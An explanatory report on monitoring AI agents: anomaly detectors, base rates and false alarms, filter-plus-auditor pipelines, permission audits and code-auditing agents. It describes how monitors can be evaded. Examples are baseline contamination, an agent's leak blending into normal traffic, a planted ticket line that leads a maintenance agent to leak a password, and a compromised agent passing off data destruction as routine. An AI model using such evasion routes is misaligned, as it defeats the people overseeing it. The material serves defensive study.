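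The agent's behavior can also change after the detector has learned it, which specialists call drift. A new model or a reworded prompt may alter the order of its steps, the number of calls and the wording of its messages overnight, without any attack. In a mild test, Naagarajan and Streif made the same model choose its words more randomly. The AUC of the old baseline fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and a new baseline brought it back to 0.814. Replacing the model that played the customers had a much larger effect. The AUC of the text detector fell from 0.805 to 0.547, barely better than chance. The detector that used internal activity held up, but a company that rents its model can't build one.

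A program can detect drift without identifying its cause. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a planned update to parking-service software, after which one component's processor use swung between idle and saturated. The system recommended retraining only if three drift detectors agreed, which they did about ten minutes after the update. The system would presumably have recommended retraining too if an intruder's program had caused the same change, and retraining would then have made the intruder's activity part of the baseline.

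The learning data may also already contain harmful activity, which lowers the scores of later cases. Suppose 9 of the 990 earlier steps after a file read were undiscovered leaks. The next leak would have a probability of 10/1,000 and score 6.6 bits. With 99 earlier leaks, it would score 3.3 bits, the same as the harmless step of reading a file after an edit.

Contamination of the baseline harms some detectors more than others, depending on what they learn from. Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to the baseline until they made up 30% of it. The AUC of the text detector fell from 0.857 to 0.753, because each failed run contributed its distinctive wording. The AUC of the internal activity detector barely changed, since most steps in a failed run are still normal. This is encouraging for accidental contamination, but an attacker can choose which steps to repeat, and would repeat the one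 that the detector ought to notice. TraceAegis might be especially vulnerable, because it keeps every relation between tools that it has learned. If a harmful path enters the learning data, later normal runs won't remove it.

Continually updating the baseline helps the detector adapt to drift but makes contamination worse. Suppose the detector uses the latest 990 steps after a file read, which cover 30 nights, and flags anything above 6 bits. If the maintenance agent leaks a password once a night, the detector will flag the first 15 leaks and then stop, because the leak will have become too common to score above 6 bits. If the agent instead connects once a night to the new library server, the detector will also stop flagging this after 15 nights, as the company wants. With about ten times as much history, the detector would keep flagging the leak for 156 nights, but it would also raise 156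 false alarms about the server. No speed of adaptation is right for both cases, because their counts are identical.

Fernandez fixes the baseline when the company first authorizes an agent, so that it doesn't absorb slow changes. In his tests, the detector detected each type of drift between 9 and 258 steps after it began, while rules that checked one action at a time never raised an alert. Most of these tests were simulations with simple patterns of drift. A fixed baseline also doesn't adapt to legitimate changes, so a person has to approve a new one after every migration or model update. The company could base that decision on its change records, which would include a planned change such as a new server but not a leak.

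### Sommer and Paxson's objection

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators hardly used anomaly detection against network intrusions, although researchers had studied it for decades. They argued that machine learning is much better at recognizing things similar to its examples than at finding something new. A detector trained only on normal traffic has to flag anything else as suspicious, yet normal traffic is extremely varied. Errors also have serious consequences in security, realistic test data are scarce, and operators need to know what an anomaly means, not just that it is statistically unusual. Sommer and Paxson thought the method could still be useful, and advised researchers to choose a narrow target and understand why a detector succeeds or fails.

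Later work has partly followed that advice. TraceAegis builds a separate baseline for each workflow, which reduces the variety it must accept as normal. An agent's log may also include the task, which can supply some of the missing meaning.

Operators have also found anomaly detection useful in practice outside security. *Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (2026) reports that a detector without labelled examples repeatedly found behaviour that engineers considered relevant in a live telephone network. Experts still had to decide which large statistical deviations were real problems and when a lasting anomaly had become the new normal. The network's faults also weren't deliberately concealed, whereas a misbehaving agent might try to hide its actions.

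These detectors remain difficult to test. Zavrak found that a classifier that used little more than tool names had an AUC of 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data. When the test contained only new tasks, the AUC fell to 0.64, which is not much better than chance. The classifier had largely learned to recognize tasks instead of attacks, so a company that relied on the first figure would have overestimated how well it worked on new tasks.

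Security specialists are still divided in much the same way. One expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* considered anomaly detection the best available way to find previously unseen threats, but warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal behaviour, as the leak through the approved messaging tool does. Other interviews indicated that hand-written signatures of known threats had historically been more effective than automatic anomaly flags.

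## False alarms, cost and agents that investigate flagged activity

Harmless runs vastly outnumber harmful ones, so a detector that separates the two well can still raise more false alarms than a security team can handle. The fourth premise requires the number of false alarms to stay manageable, which depends on precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Precision depends on the detector and on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful.

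### Why most flags are false

Let b be the base rate, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Of all runs, a share b × TPR are harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − b) × FPR are harmless and flagged. Bayes' rule divides the first share by the sum of the two:

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

The table applies the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured at Purdue University (a TPR of 72.8% and an FPR of 5.9%) to 100,000 runs at two assumed base rates.

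| | 1 run in 1,000 is harmful | 1 run in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 100 | 10 |
| Harmful runs flagged | 73 | 7 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 5,894 | 5,899 |
| Precision | 1.2% | 0.12% |

In the Purdue test, more than half of the runs were unsafe, and 59 of the 63 flagged runs were true detections, a precision of 94%. A company would get much lower precision on its own agents if unsafe runs were rare, even if the detector worked as well as it did in the test.

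Axelsson made this argument about ordinary computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is to judge a test by its accuracy and ignore how rare the condition is. If a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson then imagined a small installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them harmful. Even a detector that caught both intrusions would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. The false-positive rate affects this share, called precision, far more than the true-positive rate does. If the detector caught 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate,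 precision would fall only to about 58%. If it caught every intrusion but had a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and precision would be about 2%.

The anomaly detectors in the studies that Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times too high for this installation. Some detectors that used signatures of known attacks came close to the target. Those systems are long out of date, but the arithmetic still applies. Axelsson also cautioned that nobody had shown the target to be impossible to reach, and that an intruder who stays longer affects more events, which gives the detector more chances to catch the intrusion.

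If one agent run in 1,000 is harmful and the detector catches 72.8% of harmful runs, the false-positive rate must be about 0.07% for half of the flags to be correct. That is about 80 times lower than 5.9%.

A detector's false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per run. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of tool calls and its errors are independent, it will flag 5.9% of harmless runs with six calls, like the night run, and 33% of those with 40 calls. The per-call rate in a vendor's brochure can therefore look much better than the same detector's per-run rate.

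### What a false alarm costs

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Security specialists have long known that a burglar can exploit this by trying the alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to hearing it go off for nothing.

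False alarms also take time to investigate. Google Cloud says a person typically takes 30 minutes to analyze a security alert. At that rate, the 5,967 flags in the first column of the table would take nearly 3,000 hours, or about 41 hours for each harmful run found. Google Cloud reports that its triage agent needs 60 seconds per alert and handled more than five million alerts in a year. These were conventional security alerts, not flags on agent traces, and the figures don't measure how often the agent was right. But if an agent's verdicts are good enough, a company can use a filter that raises far more false alarms than its staff could examine.

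### A cheap filter and a costly examiner

In a two-stage design, a cheap filter examines everything and passes a few cases to a costly auditor agent. The filter saves money, and the auditor removes many of the filter's false alarms. A run raises an alarm only if both stages flag it, so the rates multiply:

overall TPR = TPR of the filter × TPR of the auditor on the harmful runs it receives

The false-positive rates multiply in the same way. As an example with invented rates, suppose 100 of 100,000 runs are harmful, and the filter sends the auditor 80% of the harmful runs and 2% of the harmless ones. The auditor recognizes 90% of the harmful runs it reads.

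| Design | Runs the auditor reads | Harmful runs found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter; auditor wrongly flags 5% | 100,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Filter; auditor wrongly flags 5% of what it receives | 2,078 | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Filter; auditor wrongly flags 20% of what it receives | 2,078 | 72 | 400 | 15% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the second, because the harmless runs that get through the filter are the odd-looking ones, and an auditor may well find those harder to clear than ordinary runs.

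The filter discards 20 of the 100 harmful runs before the auditor sees them, so even a perfect auditor would find only 80. A filter based on rarity would discard cases like the leak through the approved messaging tool, which scored only 2.3 bits in the earlier example.

A company can send the auditor a random sample of what the filter discards, as OpenAI does with 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag. In this example, a 5% sample would recover an average of one of the 20 lost runs and more than triple the number of runs the auditor has to read. The sample is therefore mainly useful for estimating how much the filter misses.

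Alternatively, an agent can search the logs for trouble without a filter. Grislain objects that interactive search finds only what the searcher already knows to look for, so finding an event that no query describes requires scoring everything. Some experimental evidence supports this. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), a benchmark by Chona and colleagues asked agents to find the times of malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints, and the leading models of early 2026 did very badly. Newer models may do better, but reading everything would still be expensive.

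### Datadog's pipeline

In Datadog's pilot, Mambark selects about 10,000 candidates a day from 10 billion events, and an AI agent investigates each one. For a suspicious login, it might look up the user's recent activity, check whether the machine has the latest security updates, consult reports of known threats, and then explain its verdict.

Grislain estimates that running a leading language model on every event could cost a large company tens of millions of dollars a day, while the Mambark stage and the agent would each cost tens of dollars a day. These rough figures leave at most about a cent for each investigation, which is very little for several steps of work by a leading model. Grislain also says the shortlist reduces costs by about four orders of magnitude, but his other figures imply six. Even the smaller saving would justify using a filter.

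The shortlist includes only one event in a million. Suppose harmless novelties, such as the first connection to a new library server, make up one event in 100,000. That would be 100,000 a day, ten times as many as the agent can handle, so a leak would reach the agent only if it looked stranger than most of them.

The agent also has to be accurate. If 10 of the 10,000 candidates were real attacks and the agent wrongly reported 5.9% of the others as attacks, the security team would receive about 590 false alarms a day. Grislain says Mambark provides recall (the true-positive rate) and the agent provides precision, but he gives neither figure for the whole pipeline. His account is a vendor's description of a pilot that covers security events in general, not the logs of AI agents. Whatever the pipeline's recall and precision, an agent that sees only a shortlist has fewer opportunities to act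 on a hallucination.

### Google's three layers

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection applies the same idea to the traces of AI agents. Google Cloud describes three layers:

- Statistical models and small machine-learning models scan the traffic and pick out unusual sessions.
- A language model reads the selected sessions, reaches a verdict and explains it in plain language.
- A closer analysis examines individual tool calls in the session, including the history of their parameters.

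*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This produces no errors or explicit policy violations, but the pattern of use is unusual. A statistical layer can detect the pattern, but it can't tell whether someone is taking stock or a competitor is copying the catalogue. The language model is more likely to distinguish the two because it can read the user's request.

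The service analyzes stored logs after the agent has acted, so it doesn't delay the agent, but it can't block a call. Google Cloud automatically recognizes eligible agents and lists them as "monitored", but it doesn't read an agent's logs until the customer enables analysis for that agent.

Agent Threat Detection, a separate service, covers some of what the statistical layer might discard. It looks for known signs of attack, such as connections to addresses with a bad record, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. It can therefore detect an attack with one of these signs even if the activity isn't statistically unusual.

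Agent Anomaly Detection was in private preview in September 2026, and Google Cloud's overview of it gives no error rates. Pogorelec quotes a Google engineer on a planned feature that would let customers write their own detectors and check them against past traffic. A company could use this to estimate the false-positive rate on its own agents. It would learn little about the true-positive rate unless the past traffic contained attacks that somebody had already identified.

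### How an auditor agent investigates a flag

Suppose the filter flags the night run. The auditor agent first reads the task and the trace and builds a timeline. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, separates this step from explaining why the agent acted as it did. The timeline lists tool calls, file operations, network requests and scheduled tasks to establish what the agent did and when. The investigator also checks the records against each other at this stage. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the session's transcript can be a sign that somebody tampered with the transcript.

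Delegated work needs particular care because a sub-agent's transcript may show an instruction as coming from a user when another agent sent it. The OpenClaw study follows session identifiers from the sub-agent back to its parent to find the real source.

The second step is to form explanations. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that failed at a task after using both web pages and a stored collection of documents. An analyst lists three possible causes: the model hallucinated, somebody manipulated a web page, or somebody planted a false document in the collection. Only the last two are security problems, and each calls for a different repair. For the night run, the list might look like this:

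| Explanation | Records to check | What they would show if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The tests need the password, and the address belongs to a library server | Test code; other programs' network records | A database connection in the tests; regular use of the address elsewhere |
| The agent obeyed a planted line | Full text and edit history of ticket 4127 | An instruction to send the file, from somebody outside the team |
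| An intruder controls the agent's account | Sign-in records | A sign-in from an unfamiliar machine |
| The model made a mistake | Ticket, code and settings | No mention of the file or the address anywhere |

Next, the auditor queries those records. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for security investigations, instructs one of its agents to write down before every query what it knows, which hypotheses it is testing and what it still needs. The agent can search records of logins, email, individual computers and data transfers, among others. In *ProvAgent* (2026), an investigator agent confirms that a flagged item is malicious, follows the records next to it and proposes new clues, with a reason for each. An investigation can grow this way from one web request to every agent that contacted the same address.

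The auditor then has to weigh its findings. A finding is useful only if some explanations predict it and others don't. All the tests passed in the night run, but they would have passed under any of the four explanations, so that result doesn't help the auditor choose between them.

With the Purdue error rates and one harmful run in 1,000, the odds that a flagged run is harmful are about 1 to 81. To raise them to 9 to 1, the auditor needs findings with a combined likelihood ratio of about 730. Three findings would be enough if they were independent and each were nine times as common in harmful flagged runs as in harmless ones. If the agent says in both its reasoning and its change request that the tests needed a password, that counts as one finding, because the same model wrote both.

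Finally, the auditor gives a verdict with the supporting records. A useful report also identifies what to repair. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* calls for identifying the exact poisoned file among hundreds of documents, and the place in the program where an extra log entry would make the next incident easier to diagnose. For the night run, the report should name the line in ticket 4127 and the password to change. Somebody then has to decide whether to act. Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026) describes a process in which Google's agents analyse alerts and query records from several vendors' products, but a person approves any countermeasure.

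### Does looking things up improve the verdict?

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested whether these steps help. They used ordinary network and server logs, not agent traces. One half-hour of web server logs contained an attack, and another did not. In both cases the language model received a statistical overview of the logs and an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour".

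In the full procedure, the first call to the model chose up to four ready-made database queries and could add one of its own. It had to include a keyword search. A program ran the queries, and a second call summarized the results. A third call either labeled the alert malicious, benign or uncertain, or chose a further round of investigation, with a limit of two rounds. For comparison, the third call also judged the alert from the overview alone. Each of four models completed both the full procedure and the comparison 100 times.

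| Model | Attack: "malicious" from the overview alone | Attack: "malicious" after queries | No attack: "benign" after queries | No attack: "uncertain" after queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 85% | 14% |

When the four models could run queries, they recognized the attack in 92.5% of investigations and made a wrong accusation in only 2 of 400 investigations of the quiet half-hour. No model recognized the attack without queries. This is good evidence that an examiner needs access to other records.

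The results are weaker evidence that the procedure would reduce a security team's workload. Investigations of the quiet period ended in "uncertain" 43% of the time, and a person would have to review those cases. GPT-5-mini never cleared the harmless case, so it would have saved its users no work on false alarms. Eilertsen and colleagues prefer uncertainty to wrong verdicts, which is reasonable as long as the uncertain cases don't leave the team with too much to review.

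The attack was also easy to detect. One summary cites 286 failed logins for a single user, and the instructions had told the model to look for repeated login failures. All 100 repetitions used the same two half-hours, so they show how consistent a model is, not how well it would handle 100 different cases. The four models are small, and stronger ones were available by the time the paper appeared.

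### The Purdue experiment

The Purdue experiment, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, is more relevant because it used the traces of AI agents. It compared an auditor that examined every action with one that examined only the actions a filter selected.

The traces came from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of office tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. The agents ran on four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs that received the same label from a program that checked the system's final state and a language model that read the run. They excluded runs in which the agent tried to do something unsafe but failed. This left 303 runs, with 154 for development and 149 (81 unsafe and 68 safe) for the final test.

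The filter applies fixed rules. Some check only the action the agent is about to take, and others also check earlier events, for example to detect a destructive command that follows a colleague's request. When a rule selects an action, the auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, receives the task, the reasons for the selection and the agent's recent records. It answers "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious" and cites the records that support its answer. One "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" verdicts flag the run.

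This auditor judges what it receives without looking anything up, so in practice it is closer to an LLM monitor than to the investigator of the night run. In live use it would give its verdict before the action took place, making it a guard as well. The benchmark test replayed finished runs, so it couldn't show how an agent would respond to a block.

| Method | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
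|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Filter before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Filter after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The number of tokens largely determines the cost. The tuned filter used 69% fewer tokens than the full audit and halved the false-positive rate, but its detection rate was nearly nine percentage points lower. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would rise from 0.7% to 1.2%. Of the tuned filter's 59 detections, 14 came only from the model provider's refusal to process the trace, which the test counted as a flag.

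### How tuning changed the filter

The untuned filter selected nearly three times as many actions as the tuned one and still caught half as many unsafe runs, so the choice of rules and instructions matters more than the number of audits. A second language model did the tuning. In each of five rounds it saw examples of misses and false alarms, and rewrote both the filter's rules and the auditor's instructions. Zhang and colleagues kept a revision only if it improved this score:

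J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × (cost / original cost)

The score gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms, which is sensible for a test set with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs. But if 100 of 100,000 runs are harmful, one more point of detection catches one more harmful run, while one more point of false alarms flags 999 more harmless ones. A company tuning its own filter would need to weight false alarms far more heavily.

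Tuning raised the detection rate on every set of runs, but its effect on false alarms varied:

| Runs | Unsafe runs flagged, before and after tuning | Safe runs flagged, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 80 runs used for tuning | 47.5%, 95.0% | 5.0%, 7.5% |
| 74 validation runs | 31.7%, 78.0% | 12.1%, 24.2% |
| 149 test runs | 37.0%, 72.8% | 13.2%, 5.9% |

The drop from 95.0% to 72.8% is unsurprising for rules fitted to one set of tasks and applied to new ones. The false-positive rate of 24.2% on the validation runs is more worrying, because many of those tasks had also appeared in the tuning data, which should if anything have made the validation runs easier than the test runs. Zhang and colleagues explain that the validation set included safe runs that repeatedly drew "suspicious" verdicts. Real companies will have such runs too. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, precision at the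 validation rates would be about 0.3%.

The two rates also come from small samples, with 8 false alarms in 33 safe runs in validation and 4 in 68 in the test. The combined rate is 12 in 101, or about 12%, which may be a better guide than either rate alone. The test result alone is compatible with an actual rate of about 2% to 14%.

Some of the difference comes from the rule that flags a run after three "suspicious" verdicts. The rule added eight detections and one false alarm in the test, but two detections and five false alarms in validation.

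### What the filter and the auditor missed

The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned system missed. In five, the filter skipped the decisive action because no rule covered that kind of action or the log recorded it in too little detail. Better rules could prevent these misses but not the other five, in which the auditor examined the relevant actions and rated their severity too low to flag the run.

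The totals imply that the tuned system caught three runs that the full audit missed, so reading more isn't always better. They also imply that 12 of the 81 unsafe runs escaped both. The filter can't have caused those misses, since the full audit had no filter.

Zhang and colleagues also built two small multi-agent systems. In the first, an outside attacker sends messages to try to obtain a secret key. In the second, a compromised agent presents the destruction of a data store as routine maintenance. Each system had ten attacks and ten harmless runs. With or without the filter, the auditor flagged every attack at the harmful action and flagged no harmless runs. The filter cut the number of tokens by 82% in the first system and 86% in the second.

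The savings came mostly from harmless runs, where the filter found almost nothing to select. This is encouraging for a company whose runs are nearly all harmless. But the harmless runs included none of the legitimate sensitive operations that cause false alarms in practice, such as a real request for the key. Zero false alarms in 20 runs is also compatible with an actual rate of up to about 14%.

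### What better tests would need

Other tests from 2026 cover parts of the problem. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests LLM monitors on violations of safety rules and permissions, on flattery and bias, and on cheating at a task's scoring. It separately measures the share of misbehaviour that a monitor misses and the share of harmless behaviour that it flags. A company can combine those two rates with its own base rate of misbehaviour, which it can't do with a single accuracy figure. Zhang and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that monitors have to trade missed incidents against false alarms. *LEGION* gives its agents weak signals hidden in deliberate noise and tools to investigate them, so it tests the searching that the Purdue auditor never had to do. However, its agents work with an ordinary security team's tools rather than with records of what AI agents did.

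All such tests depend on correct labels. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results, so they knew what had gone wrong in each run. They compared three automatic labels: whether the final answer was right, whether the agent visibly rechecked the result, and whether the fault spread. Across eight models, the labels disagreed systematically. For instance, an agent may reach the right answer without visibly rechecking the result. A security test that relied on one of these labels would count some correct flags as false alarms and some misses as successes.

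Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring two labels to agree, but this removed the ambiguous runs, which an auditor in a real company would still have to judge. The problem grows as detectors improve. If 1% of the runs labelled safe are in fact unsafe, a test can't confirm a false-positive rate of 0.07%, because even a perfect detector would appear to raise false alarms on 1% of them. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.07%, a detector would also have to examine more than 4,000 harmless runs without flagging one, and the Purdue test set had only 68 harmless runs.

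## Agents that keep checking permissions, settings and code

Auditor agents that examine a system's current state have an easier job in one respect than detectors that search logs of past activity. Harmful runs are rare, so these detectors raise many false alarms. Excessive permissions and faulty code are much more common, and they stay in place long enough for somebody to check them. With the error rates from the Purdue experiment, about 58% of alarms would be correct if one case in ten were harmful, compared with 1.2% if one in 1,000 were.

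The auditor compares the system's state with a written policy. It lists who has which permissions, where the company keeps its passwords and keys, which connections the network rules allow, which tools the agents have, and what the code does. It reports any differences and repeats the comparison after each change, because an exception made in a hurry can create a security gap the day after an audit.

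### How this differs from a scanner and a penetration test

A scanner runs a fixed list of checks. In an example from Wazuh, an open-source security platform, a Windows 11 computer passed 121 of 473 tests. Such checks need few resources and are consistent, but they aren't adjusted for what a particular computer or agent is for. One check in Rencore's *Governance guide* rates high-privilege permissions, such as the right to send mail, as a high-severity risk in any agent that holds them. It would flag even an agent whose job is to send mail.

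Some products that their makers call agents work much like scanners. agent.ceo's *Automated Security Auditing with AI CSO Agents* (2026) describes a "Chief Security Officer" agent that examines the company's agent platform every 15 minutes. The published code is mostly fixed checks, such as whether each agent has its own access token.

In a penetration test, people or programs try to break into a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI's use of its models to attack its own training environment is an example. A successful attack proves that a weakness is real, but a failed one gives little evidence about routes nobody tried. An auditor that inspects the system's state, by contrast, would report an unnecessary access right even if nobody yet knew how to exploit it.

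### One cycle on the maintenance agent

Suppose an auditor agent checks the maintenance agent the day before the night run, when the log holds 300 earlier runs. The auditor collects the maintenance agent's current permissions from the file system, the firewall and the company's account system, then compares them with the policy and the log.

| Action | Policy | Current permission | Uses in 300 runs | Auditor's next step |
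|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Allowed | Yes | 300 | None |
| Read the credentials file | Not allowed | Yes | 0 | Verify, then propose removal |
| Contact outside addresses | Library server only | Any address | 0 | Propose a narrower rule |
| Delete old test files | Allowed | Yes | 0 | Ask whether the policy is out of date |
| Accept its own change requests | Not allowed | Yes | 2 | Investigate the two runs |

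The auditor needs both the permissions and the log to find rights that the agent has but never uses, such as the right to read the credentials file. It also needs the policy to check whether the agent should have the rights it does use. If the agent had been leaking a password from that file every night, the log would show regular reads, and an auditor that removed only unused rights would leave that right in place.

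The auditor then has to verify that the agent doesn't need the file. If the agent needs a right in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no use in n runs is:

P(no use) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If one run in 100 needs the file, the chance that a log shows no use of it is 74% after 30 runs but only 5% after 300. This calculation doesn't work for jobs that follow a calendar, because an agent might need a permission only for the year-end report and leave it unused for 11 months.

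A test script may also use the password without leaving a record in the agent's log. The auditor therefore searches the test code for a database connection and runs the tests in a copy of the system where the agent lacks the permission. If the tests pass, the auditor proposes removing the permission and attaches the policy, the current permission and the test results. After a person approves and makes the change, the auditor lists the agent's permissions again, because the agent may also have the permission through a group.

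The planted line in ticket 4127 could still mislead the agent the next night, but its attempt to read the credentials file would fail. The refused call would appear in the log and give an anomaly detector a clearer signal, because ordinary runs don't contain refused calls. The narrower network rule would also block the outside address, in case the agent found the password somewhere else.

### Microsoft's internal system and hve-core

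Microsoft uses a more elaborate cycle on its own cloud services, with a system it doesn't sell. The system first identifies a service's components, data flows and the points where one component has to trust another. It then builds an "assurance tree", which divides broad security requirements into smaller ones that suit the service. In the identity branch, for example, one of the smaller requirements is that the code checks a login token's issuer and expiry date. Agents then look for evidence of each control in the code, the settings and the running service.

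The system also looks for weaknesses that become serious in combination. In Microsoft's example, one service trusts another too readily, an access token grants more than the service needs, and a setting exposes an internal interface to a neighbouring part of the network. Each component passes its own review, but together they leave the service vulnerable. The maintenance agent is a simpler case. Its permission to read the credentials file is much more dangerous because the agent can also contact any outside address.

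Microsoft reports that its security engineers have confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings as genuine, and that reviews that once took weeks now take hours. The confirmation rate is good evidence of precision, although Microsoft was checking its own system and doesn't give the number of findings. The rate doesn't measure how many weaknesses the system missed.

Microsoft's open-source hve-core project, a collection of prompts and agents for software development, has a more modest design. In June 2026 a contributor, vdstrizhkova, in *feat(agents): add Security Auditor for plan-vs-repo gap analysis*, proposed an agent that compares a project's security plan with its current code. It sorts the results into five categories:

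- controls that are in place as planned
- controls that have weakened since the plan
- known risks that remain open
- threats that the plan didn't foresee
- parts of the plan that no longer apply

The proposed agent writes a report but doesn't change the plan or the code. A reviewer approved it after 62 automatic checks passed, but those checks covered things such as file formats and the project's existing tests. The proposal doesn't describe a complete run on a real plan.

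Microsoft's *Security Planning*, a later document from hve-core, offers the comparison as instructions that several of the project's agents can share. The instructions require an agent with incomplete evidence to report "insufficient evidence" instead of zero findings, so that readers don't mistake an unexamined area for a safe one.

By default, the comparison ignores files that contain agents' prompts and instructions, because the contributor expected them to produce noise. It would therefore miss a change to the maintenance agent's standing instructions in such a file unless the user had widened the scope. In its *Security Architect Guide*, Microsoft warns that hve-core's security agents may miss critical threats and don't replace scanners, penetration tests or qualified reviewers.

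### What code-auditing agents have found

Most published results concern code, not permissions or settings. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced its code auditor as Aardvark in a private beta in October 2025 and began releasing it as Codex Security in March 2026. According to OpenAI, the agent first writes a threat model, which describes what the software does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The customer can edit the threat model. The agent then searches for flaws, tests them in a sandbox where possible and proposes fixes.

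Google's CodeMender, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in October 2025, focuses on repairing code. Google DeepMind also credited Big Sleep, another Google AI project, with helping to show that AI can find unknown flaws in well-tested software. CodeMender became a managed product in July 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*).

Anthropic uses Claude Mythos Preview and other models to search open-source software, and publishes running totals of the findings (Anthropic, 2026). This work runs alongside Project Glasswing, a programme that since April 2026 has given selected organizations access to Mythos to secure their own software.

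| System | Period | Published result | Published evidence on false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Security | 30 days to March 2026 | 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in 1.2 million code changes | False-positive rate fell by more than 50% during the beta |
| CodeMender | Six months to October 2025 | 72 fixes contributed to open-source projects | The figure counts fixes, not reports |
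| Anthropic's open-source search | November 2025 to November 2, 2026 | 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside firms reviewed 6,376 | Firms rejected 5.8% of those they reviewed |

OpenAI reports critical findings in fewer than 0.1% of code changes and takes this as a sign that the system keeps noise low, but a small number of reports can still be mostly wrong. The drop in false positives also leaves the error rate unclear, since a fall from 80% to 39% and a fall from 10% to 4% would both fit the description. The 14 CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software flaws) that came from OpenAI's reports to open-source projects are better evidence, though 14 is very few compared with the 11,353 findings in the beta.

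Anthropic's figures are more informative because outside security firms reproduced the findings, confirming 94.2% of those they reviewed. However, Anthropic hired the firms and prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate also includes duplicates and real bugs that a project's maintainers don't intend to fix.

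In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, compared these claims with Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the project began. The ledger marked 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, so Garrity doubted the confirmation rate. The withdrawals are weak evidence of false reports, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and issues a new one. But Garrity was right to question the bookkeeping, because Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings at the time, more than twice as many as the ledger, and in November the company lowered three other totals after finding many duplicates.

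Garrity also cites the case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers received five reports from Mythos. One was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false. If each report had a 5.8% chance of being false, three or more of the five would be false less than once in 500 times. The rate of false reports for curl was therefore probably higher than the average, perhaps because so many people had already searched its code.

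Outsiders still can't check most of the findings. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details and asking readers to trust it, and disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use. Its public ledger contains a hash of each finding, which will let readers check later that the text hasn't changed, but not that the finding was correct.

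### More findings than people can repair

Finding flaws is now faster than the rest of the work. The May figures below are from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted at the time by the security site Openwall (2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

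The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over these 164 days, reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without an independent check.

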